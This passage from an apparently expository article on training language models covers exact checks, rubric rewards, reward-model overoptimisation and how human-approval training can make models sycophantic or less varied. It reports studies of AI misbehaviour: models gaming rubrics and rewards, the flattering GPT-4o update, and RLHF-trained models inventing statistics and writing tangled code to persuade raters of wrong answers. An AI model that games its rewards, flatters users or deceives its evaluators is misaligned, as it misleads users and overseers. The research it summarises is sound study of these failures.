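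On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the model's score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. It reached 86.7% when the team took the most common of 16 answers. Its solutions became much longer, and it increasingly checked its own work and tried other approaches, although this training contained no examples of either.

R1-Zero was awkward to use, however. It mixed English and Chinese in the same solution, its reasoning was hard to read, and it was weak at writing and general questions, which its rewards didn't cover. DeepSeek therefore trained another model, R1, in four stages:

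| Model | Mathematics (AIME 2024) | Science (GPQA Diamond) | Following instructions (IFEval) | Chat (AlpacaEval 2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 75.8 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| R1 after SFT on thousands of readable examples | 59.0 | 66.1 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| After reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 70.7 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| After SFT on reasoning and general examples | 78.1 | 71.2 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
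| Final R1, after adding preference rewards | 79.8 | 71.5 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

Readable examples improved R1's ability to follow instructions, and the preference stage brought the largest gain in chat, but neither was needed for mathematics. R1 led R1-Zero by 1.9 points on the AIME, which is about half a problem on a 30-problem test. R1 stayed below R1-Zero on the science questions, and on a Chinese mathematics olympiad it scored 78.8% to R1-Zero's 88.1%.

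To stop its model from mixing languages, DeepSeek rewarded the share of words in the intended language. A program computed the reward, but people had decided that readable text was worth the slight drop in performance it caused.

The preference stage is weaker evidence for human feedback than it looks, because a model made the comparisons used to train the reward model for helpfulness. DeepSeek had its earlier chatbot, DeepSeek-V3, compare 66,000 pairs of answers. The comparison prompt also followed the format of Arena-Hard, a benchmark with an LLM judge. R1's score on Arena-Hard then rose from 75.6 to 92.3. AlpacaEval uses an LLM judge too, so the gains on both benchmarks may come partly from learning to produce answers that LLM judges rate highly. DeepSeek did use human annotation to create examples for tasks without a reliable check.

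### The human work behind an exact check

Only the final stage of R1-Zero's training, reinforcement learning, used no worked solutions written by humans. Its base model had already been trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books, including a great deal of mathematics and code. *DeepSeek-R1* credits this earlier training with enabling the model to produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. AlphaGo Zero could start from random moves because one side wins every game, but a model that produced random tokens would almost never solve an AIME problem and so would have little to learn from. Some of the web pages also contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so human feedback given to those models may have influenced R1-Zero indirectly.

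People also write many of the problems and tests. A test suite checks only the cases that its author thought of, so a program can pass it and still fail on others. Formal proof removes this gap because it can establish that a program meets its specification for every possible input. In the language Lean, for example, a computer can verify every step of a proof. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) uses Lean's checks to train a model that proves theorems. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to proofs about software.

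The specification can still be wrong. Suppose it says that a sorting program must return a list in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, and a computer can prove that it does. Someone has to notice that the output must also contain the same items as the input.

Exact checks can also be too slow. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because evaluating each attempt took so long, and R1 was little better than DeepSeek-V3 in that area.

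### From a rubric to a reward

No program can verify that medical advice is safe and clear, but a rubric can divide that judgement into smaller ones. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each question. During training, another model judged the answers against them. In the simplest version, the reward is the weighted share of criteria that an answer meets:

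```
reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria
```

One of their questions concerns a man whose blood is dangerously acidic. He needs 780 units of sodium bicarbonate according to a standard formula, but the reference answer is to give only about 150 in the first four hours, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. The table scores two invented answers on four criteria adapted from the published rubric, using the team's weights for essential, important, optional and pitfall criteria.

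| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends about 150 units in the first four hours | 1.0 | met | not met |
| Explains why the first dose is only a partial correction | 0.7 | met | not met |
| Says that the test results indicate a severe case | 0.3 | not met | met |
| Warns about correcting the problem too quickly | 0.9 | not met | met |
| **Reward** | | **1.7 / 2.9 = 0.59** | **1.2 / 2.9 = 0.41** |

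GRPO would make answer A more likely than answer B. But if B recommends all 780 units at once, it gets a reward of 0.41 for advice that could harm the patient. If the other answers in its group scored lower, training would reinforce B.

A penalty can prevent this. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) uses a formula in which criteria with negative weights subtract from the total, only positive weights count in the denominator, and a negative result becomes 0. With a penalty of 2 for recommending the full dose at once, answer B would have 1.2 - 2 = -0.8 points and a reward of 0.

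Gunjal and colleagues also tried showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single mark from 1 to 10. This method worked better overall than adding up the weights, and they used it to compare human and generated rubrics.

### Physicians' rubrics against generated ones

HealthBench is a collection of 5,000 conversations about health, each with a rubric written by physicians. Gunjal and colleagues set aside 1,000 conversations for testing and used 3,500 of the others for training. They trained the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B, in six ways, then scored its answers to the test conversations against the physicians' rubrics:

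| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Expert answers, copied through SFT | 20.4% |
| An LLM judge's mark from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| The same, with a reference answer for comparison | 31.7% |
| Generated rubrics, written without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubrics | 34.8% |
| Generated rubrics, written with reference answers | 35.9% |

The last three arms differ only in where the rubrics came from. Rubrics generated with reference answers worked about as well as rubrics written by physicians, even though physicians' rubrics also determined the test scores, which should have favoured the arm trained on them. The generated rubrics' 1.1-point lead is too small to show that they are better. The paper gives no confidence intervals for these scores, and a separate experiment with apparently almost the same setup scored 37.2% instead of 35.9%.

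This result still depended on expert work, because HealthBench's reference answers came from physicians. It suggests that experts can contribute by writing a good answer instead of a list of criteria. Turning reference answers into rubrics was the most effective method in the table, while copying expert answers was the least effective.

A better rubric writer can partly make up for missing reference answers. In another test, a model trained with rubrics that GPT-4o wrote without references scored 34.2%, compared with 32.4% for one trained with rubrics from o3-mini, which wrote the rubrics in the table. The GPT-4o result is close to the 34.8% from physicians' rubrics, although the model trained with those used a slightly different set of conversations.

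Weighting the criteria made little difference. Removing the labels that marked criteria as essential, important, optional or pitfall raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%. Removing the pitfall criteria left the score unchanged, and Gunjal and colleagues suggest that models are poor at anticipating the mistakes worth penalising, which often takes human experience. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%.

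The experiment had no arm in which physicians chose between the model's answers, so it can't show whether rubrics work better than ordinary human feedback. In addition, a language model did all the scoring.

### Similar wording and useful training

*RubricRAG* (Dhole, 2026) found that generated rubrics often differ greatly from physicians' rubrics. When Qwen3-14B, an open model, wrote rubrics for HealthBench questions without seeing any examples, it missed 56% of the physicians' criteria, and 56% of its own criteria had no close match in the physicians' lists. Showing the model rubrics for similar questions reduced both figures to about 41%. These percentages depend heavily on what counts as a match. Under a looser threshold, only 9% of the criteria generated without examples were unmatched.

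One question came from a woman in labour at a rural health post with no surgical unit. The physicians' rubric covered what to do in specific emergencies, such as heavy bleeding, and penalised advice to try manoeuvres she couldn't perform on herself. The generated rubric mostly covered general advice about urgency and transfer.

More seriously, the rubric also penalised good behaviour. Five of its ten criteria had negative points, which are meant for bad behaviour, but all five described good behaviour. One gave -4 points to an answer that "does not downplay the urgency". The judge adds up the points for every criterion an answer meets, so an answer that met all ten would score 17 - 17 = 0. A model trained on this rubric would score higher by downplaying the danger. Errors like this may explain why physicians' own answers averaged slightly below zero under the rubrics generated without examples,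 compared with 0.37 under the physicians' rubrics.

Dhole measured how closely the rubrics matched and how well they worked for judging existing answers, but did not train a chatbot on them. Low similarity doesn't necessarily mean a rubric would train a worse model, because two rubrics can share few criteria and still rank answers in the same order. Two physicians might also write quite different lists. Gunjal and colleagues found that some generated rubrics can train a model about as well as physicians' rubrics do, though they used different models from Dhole's to write the rubrics, and the best one had reference answers.

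Rubrics that closely resemble an expert's aren't necessarily useful either. Dhole fine-tuned one rubric writer on physicians' rubrics and gave another a few random examples. The fine-tuned writer's rubrics matched the physicians' wording more closely, but the scores they produced for answers agreed no better with the scores from the physicians' rubrics.

### Bad answers that pass

A reward needs to withstand a policy that is trying to maximise it. Suppose a rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the answer says Paris. An answer that places Paris in Asia gets full marks. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, use this example to introduce a method for finding such gaps before training:

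1. One model writes a bad answer that is meant to satisfy every criterion in the rubric.
2. A second model confirms that the answer gets full marks, and a third confirms that it has a serious fault.
3. Another model revises the rubric. The team's program keeps the revision only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewing model approves the changes.
4. The process repeats for up to seven rounds, or until several rounds pass without an accepted revision.

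On nine sets of paired answers in which one answer was known to be better, the original rubrics gave the better answer the higher score 70.1% of the time, and the repaired rubrics did so 77.1% of the time. The repaired rubrics were hardly longer, so the improvement came from better criteria. Asking a model to describe possible faults without writing a bad answer raised accuracy only to 71.7%, which suggests that concrete examples of bad answers are much more useful than general criticism.

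Yang and colleagues then trained three small models on rubrics for 2,000 real user queries. These are their length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0:

| Model | Before training | Original rubrics | Repaired rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.6% | 18.2% | 24.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.9% | 30.2% | 33.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 40.0% | 41.7% | 42.4% |

Repairing the rubrics clearly helped the weakest model. For the strongest, it added 0.7 points, which could easily be chance on a test with 805 prompts. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) reports a larger gain from another method of improving generated rubrics, which raised Qwen2.5-7B's win rate from about 29% to 38.5%. In both experiments, GPT-4.1-mini applied the rubrics during training, and the larger GPT-4.1 judged the finished models. A fault that both models overlook would therefore affect the training without showing up in the test results.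 Neither comparison included human-written rubrics.

Even with a good rubric, the results depend on the model that applies it. Rao and Callison-Burch had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash apply 931 criteria written by experienced AI researchers to reports from three research agents. The two judges agreed on 78.5% of the decisions, a kappa of 0.53. They disagreed on about 28% of the criteria on critical analysis, but only 14–15% of those on listing items or going into depth. Rubrics therefore seem least reliable for the judgements that are hardest to turn into a checklist.

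### Deciding whether people are needed

A team can decide by asking three questions about each kind of output:

1. Is there an exact check? If a program can verify the result quickly, the team should train on that check before paying for labels. It can then add human feedback in a second arm and measure whether anything improves. If there is no exact check, a rubric written from expert answers is a sensible starting point, with human preferences as the rival arm.

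2. Does the check cover what matters? The team should try to produce bad outputs that pass, as Yang and colleagues did, and have someone who knows the subject read the highest-scoring outputs from a short training run. For code, that person might find that a program passes its tests but is impossible to maintain. If the fault can be stated precisely, the team can add it to the check. If it can't, people need to keep rating that part of the work.

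3. Who would notice if the check missed something? A programmer soon notices code that crashes, so a gap in its tests may be cheap to find after release. A patient may never notice that a confident answer recommended the wrong dose. For outputs like that, a specialist should review random samples during training and after release. The samples need to be large, because even if 300 answers contain no serious errors, the true error rate could be as high as 1%.

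## When optimising for human approval makes the system worse

People can approve of a system more even as it becomes less accurate, more flattering or more repetitive. A team that measures only approval would mistake these changes for progress, so it needs other tests to catch them.

### Pushing a reward model too far

Suppose a policy generates 1,000 answers to a question and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. That answer is probably good, but its score is probably too high. If the reward model's errors are random and vary as much as true quality does, only about half of the gain in score is real. Random errors like these slow improvement but don't reverse it. If true quality falls, there must be another cause, such as the reward model making larger errors on outputs unlike its training data.

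Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured when the fall begins. Human scores for every policy would have cost too much, so a fixed "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters took people's place. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The team trained smaller reward models on these labels, optimised policies against them, and had the gold model score the results. Two formulas fitted the gold scores well:

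```
d = sqrt( KL( trained policy || starting policy ) )

best of n:                true score = d × ( α - β × d )
reinforcement learning:   true score = d × ( α - β × log d )
```

Here d measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, where the true score is 0. The first term is the improvement, and the second is the damage that eventually overtakes it. "Best of n" means writing n answers and keeping the one with the highest learned score, which gives a KL divergence of log n - (n - 1)/n. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, the curve looks like this:

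| Answers to choose from (n) | KL divergence | d | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The learned score rises with each row of the table, but the answer chosen from 60,000 is hardly better than the one chosen from four. Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, then tested it on values up to 60,000.

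More labels and larger reward models both led to higher true scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models barely beat chance. The KL penalty, which is supposed to prevent over-optimisation, only made the true score level off sooner, much as stopping training early would. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization (2026)* points out that they found no explicit formula for the effect of the number of comparisons, so a team can't calculate from its own dataset how far it can safely train.

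The problem also occurs without reinforcement learning. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall in quality, as judged by GPT-4, for DPO and similar methods. Correcting for length during training did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

A team can find the peak by saving the policy at several points during training and having new raters compare the saved versions blind. Researchers have also proposed training several reward models and distrusting any answer on which they disagree. That could catch one model's random errors, but not errors that all the models learned from the same labellers. Gao and colleagues optimised against one reward model at a time, so their results don't show how well using several works.

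The experiment used a fixed model in place of human labellers, so it measured how far a reward model's scores diverged from that labeller's, but it could not show whether the labeller's scores were right.

### Agreeing with the user

Even a reward model that predicted people's choices perfectly would sometimes reward the wrong answer, because people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them to one that corrects them. A model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear is called sycophancy.

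In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for the source of sycophancy in 15,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, in which crowdworkers chose between two replies. They had GPT-4 describe how the replies differed on 23 features, then used a regression to estimate how much each feature affected the choice. Matching the user's views was one of the strongest predictors, but the effects were modest, with no single feature changing a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be chosen.

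The team then wrote prompts in which a user stated one of 266 misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive reply that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake above the persuasive reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the persuasive reply higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also usually preferred the explained correction, though less often when the misconception was harder.

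The test was deliberately severe, because each endorsement was the highest-scoring of 4,096 candidates under a similar reward model and the crowdworkers could not look anything up. But training also favours replies that score well, and many raters don't check facts.

Optimising against the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects. During reinforcement learning, the policy became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to praise writing that users said they liked. When the reward model was instead used to pick the best of up to 32 replies from another model, the chosen replies repeated users' mistakes less often. The effect therefore depends on the starting model and the optimisation method as well as on the ratings.

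Sharma and colleagues also tried to reduce sycophancy by inserting a request for truthful answers into the conversation before the reward model scored it. This made the chosen replies less sycophantic, but a perfect judge of truth would have done much better. Newer reward models have a similar weakness. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) found that on roughly 30–40% of prompts containing a user's bias, public reward models gave agreeing replies a higher average score than corrective ones.

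### The GPT-4o update

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April, three days after completing the release.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the sycophancy probably resulted from a combination of changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and others involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI thinks the user ratings probably amplified the shift. It called its account an early assessment and did not publish a version of the model trained without the ratings, so nobody outside the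 company can tell how much they contributed.

Before release, automated evaluations of the update looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said it felt "slightly off", but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released it because of the positive user results. Random assignment could not have revealed the problem, because the A/B test measured much the same kind of approval that the new reward had trained the model to win.

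In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". One possible fix is to ask users for ratings later, once they know how the advice turned out. OpenAI did not report testing this. Delay alone may not be enough, since users may still like a flattering chatbot months later. OpenAI did promise to add sycophancy tests and to block releases over behaviour problems even when A/B results look good.

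### Which stage makes a model sycophantic

Many researchers have blamed preference training, but tests of open models published in late 2026 point to earlier stages as well. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three model families, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, after each stage of training. These are the average percentages of sycophantic responses across the three families:

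| Behaviour | Pretrained | After SFT | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer when the user argues | 67.8 | 54.9 | 52.3 | 52.1 |
| Sides with the user's stated opinion | 71.7 | 85.4 | 88.5 | 92.9 |
| Validates the user or avoids challenging them | 47.2 | 78.3 | 78.6 | 78.4 |

Most of the sycophancy was present by the end of supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Preference training raised it in only four of the nine combinations of model family and test, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The largest increase after SFT came in a final stage that followed preference training, when OLMo 3 was trained on verifiable rewards and its rate of siding with the user rose from 81.8% to 93.5%.

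These results don't rule out human ratings as a cause of sycophancy. Chatbots write many of the examples used for SFT, and some of those chatbots were trained on human feedback, so SFT may pass on sycophancy they learned from it. AI models also probably labelled most of the preference pairs in these recipes, and human ratings might have had a different effect.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that sycophancy covers at least two behaviours with different origins. They gave multiple-choice questions to 13 model versions from five lineages. A claim placed before the question, such as "I think the answer is B", already influenced the pretrained models, which gave a professor's claim more weight than an unreliable stranger's. Most pretrained models seldom gave up a correct answer when challenged with "Are you sure?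 I don't think that's right", but this was much more common after post-training. The behaviour was already present after supervised fine-tuning, and preference training then reduced it in Tülu 3 and increased it in OLMo 2.

The two studies seem to conflict on whether pretrained models keep their answers when users object. One likely reason is that the users in Yang and colleagues' test gave arguments and citations, while the objection in the other study included no reasons.

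Yao and colleagues also show why counting changed answers can mislead us about how much a user influences a model. Suppose a model's correct answer leads a wrong one by 1 point of log-probability, and the user's claim shifts the balance by 2 points, so the model changes its answer. If further training makes the model more confident and increases the lead to 4 points, the same claim still shifts the balance by 2 points but no longer changes the answer.

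Researchers have also looked again at the human ratings themselves. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault. They had a language model grade how agreeable the replies were in three sets of human comparisons:

| Source of the comparisons | Preferred reply more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
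|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's crowdworkers | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Users of Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment, from annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Raters' preference for agreement was weak overall, and often strongest when the user was right. But when users made moral claims that the grader considered invalid, Chatbot Arena's voters still favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 percentage points, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Choosing and instructing raters differently may therefore help, but the two datasets also contain different prompts and replies, and the team did not train a model on each to test this.

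Sycophancy can also increase without further training. Across 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points.

A team can test for sycophancy by asking the same question several times and changing only the user's stated opinion. It should also object to some of the model's correct answers. Running both tests after every training stage would show which stage introduces the problem.

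### Convincing people of wrong answers

Raters who want the truth can still approve a wrong answer if they can't check it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used tasks with known answers to test whether RLHF makes this more likely.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people recruited through Upwork had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens and would take roughly 15 minutes to read, so the raters had to rely partly on the model's argument. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts and did not know which version of the model they were judging.

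The team compared models with about 7 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning. For reading, they used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, there were too few human judgements to train a reward model, so a program rewarded any solution that passed the two easiest tests. This imitated the students, who usually wrote only a few simple tests.

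| Task and reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy barely improved. With the first reward, the raters' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than chance. The last two columns cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so they don't reflect a change in which questions the model could answer.

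The trained models had become better at defending mistakes. On the reading task, they invented statistics, quoted selectively and kept their arguments consistent, whereas the earlier models sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. On the programming task, they wrote tangled code that was hard to inspect. One such program passed all of a student's tests but only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The earlier model's program for the same problem was also wrong. It passed more of the full set, 58.3%, but failed the first test a student tried.

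The reading result is stronger than the programming result, which came from only ten raters and showed a barely significant increase in their errors (p = 0.049). Both experiments compared SFT models with the same models after reinforcement learning, so the results point to reinforcement learning and the reward it used as the cause.

Several remedies are possible, but the experiment gives clear support to only one:

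- **Outcome-based feedback worked.** When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. This requires a known answer for every training question. For the reading questions, three to five people had to work out each answer without a time limit.
- Giving the training raters more time was not enough. The judgements of arguments came from people with no time limit, yet the model trained on them still misled the later raters. Tools such as search engines may help more, as they did for Skywork's annotators, but that experiment tested only reward models.
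- AI-assisted critique remains untested here. Wen and colleagues suggest having models point out flaws, debate each other or write tests for the rater, but they did not try any of these.

The researchers tried to detect the wrong answers from the model's internal activity. The method was nearly perfect at spotting flawed programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than guessing on the models in this experiment.

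The most direct check is to mix questions with known answers into every human evaluation and report accuracy separately from approval. Tracking how often raters accept wrong answers is also useful, because that rate can rise while accuracy stays the same.

### Less varied outputs

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on the Reddit summaries and human comparisons from Stiennon and colleagues' experiment. They compared SFT alone, RLHF, and a method that drew 16 summaries from the SFT model and kept the one with the highest reward.

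GPT-4 rated RLHF summaries above SFT summaries, both for Reddit posts and for unfamiliar news articles. In a separate experiment with general instructions, RLHF's advantage was largest on unfamiliar requests with several steps. The team measured variety by generating 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. The RLHF model's summaries of a given post were much more alike in wording and meaning than the SFT model's, although they contradicted one another about as often. RLHF also made summaries of different posts slightly more alike.

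Reinforcement learning, and not the reward model alone, seems to cause the loss of variety. When the team used the same reward model only to pick the best of 16 summaries, variety across posts did not fall in the same way. Strengthening the KL penalty made the summaries worse and less varied, although a stronger penalty might be expected to preserve the SFT model's variety.

Other stages can reduce variety too. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed two lines of models through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards. Most of the loss came during SFT in the "Think" line and during DPO in the "Instruct" line. Reinforcement learning then restored some variety of meaning in the Think models but reduced it further in the Instruct models. An older forum post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, found that a GPT-3 model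 trained by supervised fine-tuning had lost more variety than RLHF models had.

A team that needs varied outputs, for example to write stories, can repeat the test with 16 outputs per prompt after each training stage. The team may do better to stop after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or to keep separate models for different uses.

### Less human-like behaviour

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models predict what people do in psychology experiments. Its dataset, Psych-201, contains nearly 26 million responses from 208,021 participants. In one experiment, people decided whether words such as "airport" and "bunkpunk" exist, and one participant said "seaplane" did not. A good model of human behaviour has to give some probability to mistakes like that.

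Post-trained models predicted people's responses less well than the pretrained models they came from in almost every comparison. The average drop was 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models trained to handle images. These drops are small, but the one for instruction-trained Qwen models grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Post-trained models were also worse at predicting people's most likely response, so their more predictable outputs do not fully explain the drop.

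This evidence points to post-training as a whole, because Binz and colleagues did not separate RLHF from the other stages, and the loss also appeared in models trained for reasoning and vision. The loss is not always a disadvantage, since a tutor that solves a logic puzzle correctly is more useful than one that makes the usual human mistake. It matters more when a model has to imitate a person, for example as a simulated patient or rater.

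Further training can also make models more human-like. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on people's choices in earlier psychology experiments, predicted behaviour in new tasks better by 0.28 standard deviations on average. Human data had opposite effects depending on whether the model was trained to predict what people do, as Centaur was, or to produce what they approve of, as chatbots are.

### Automated rewards have the same weakness

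Policies also exploit automated rewards, so these problems alone are not a reason to replace human feedback with automation. Wen and colleagues cite a boat in a racing game that went in circles, hitting the same targets for points, and a summariser that earned high ROUGE scores with barely readable text. Their own programming model learned to mislead the students through training with an automatic test. Policies can similarly exploit reward models that favour length and rubrics that bad answers can satisfy.

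Training with an LLM judge can even make a model more sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained versions of a small Llama model on rubrics that emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness, and others on rubrics that played them down. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement was about 3 percentage points higher when the rubrics emphasised the values. The team had chosen values that seemed likely to have this effect, and among values picked at random, some raised the rate and others lowered it. A developer who writes "be supportive" into a rubric would therefore need to run the same sycophancy tests as one who trains on thumbs-up ratings.
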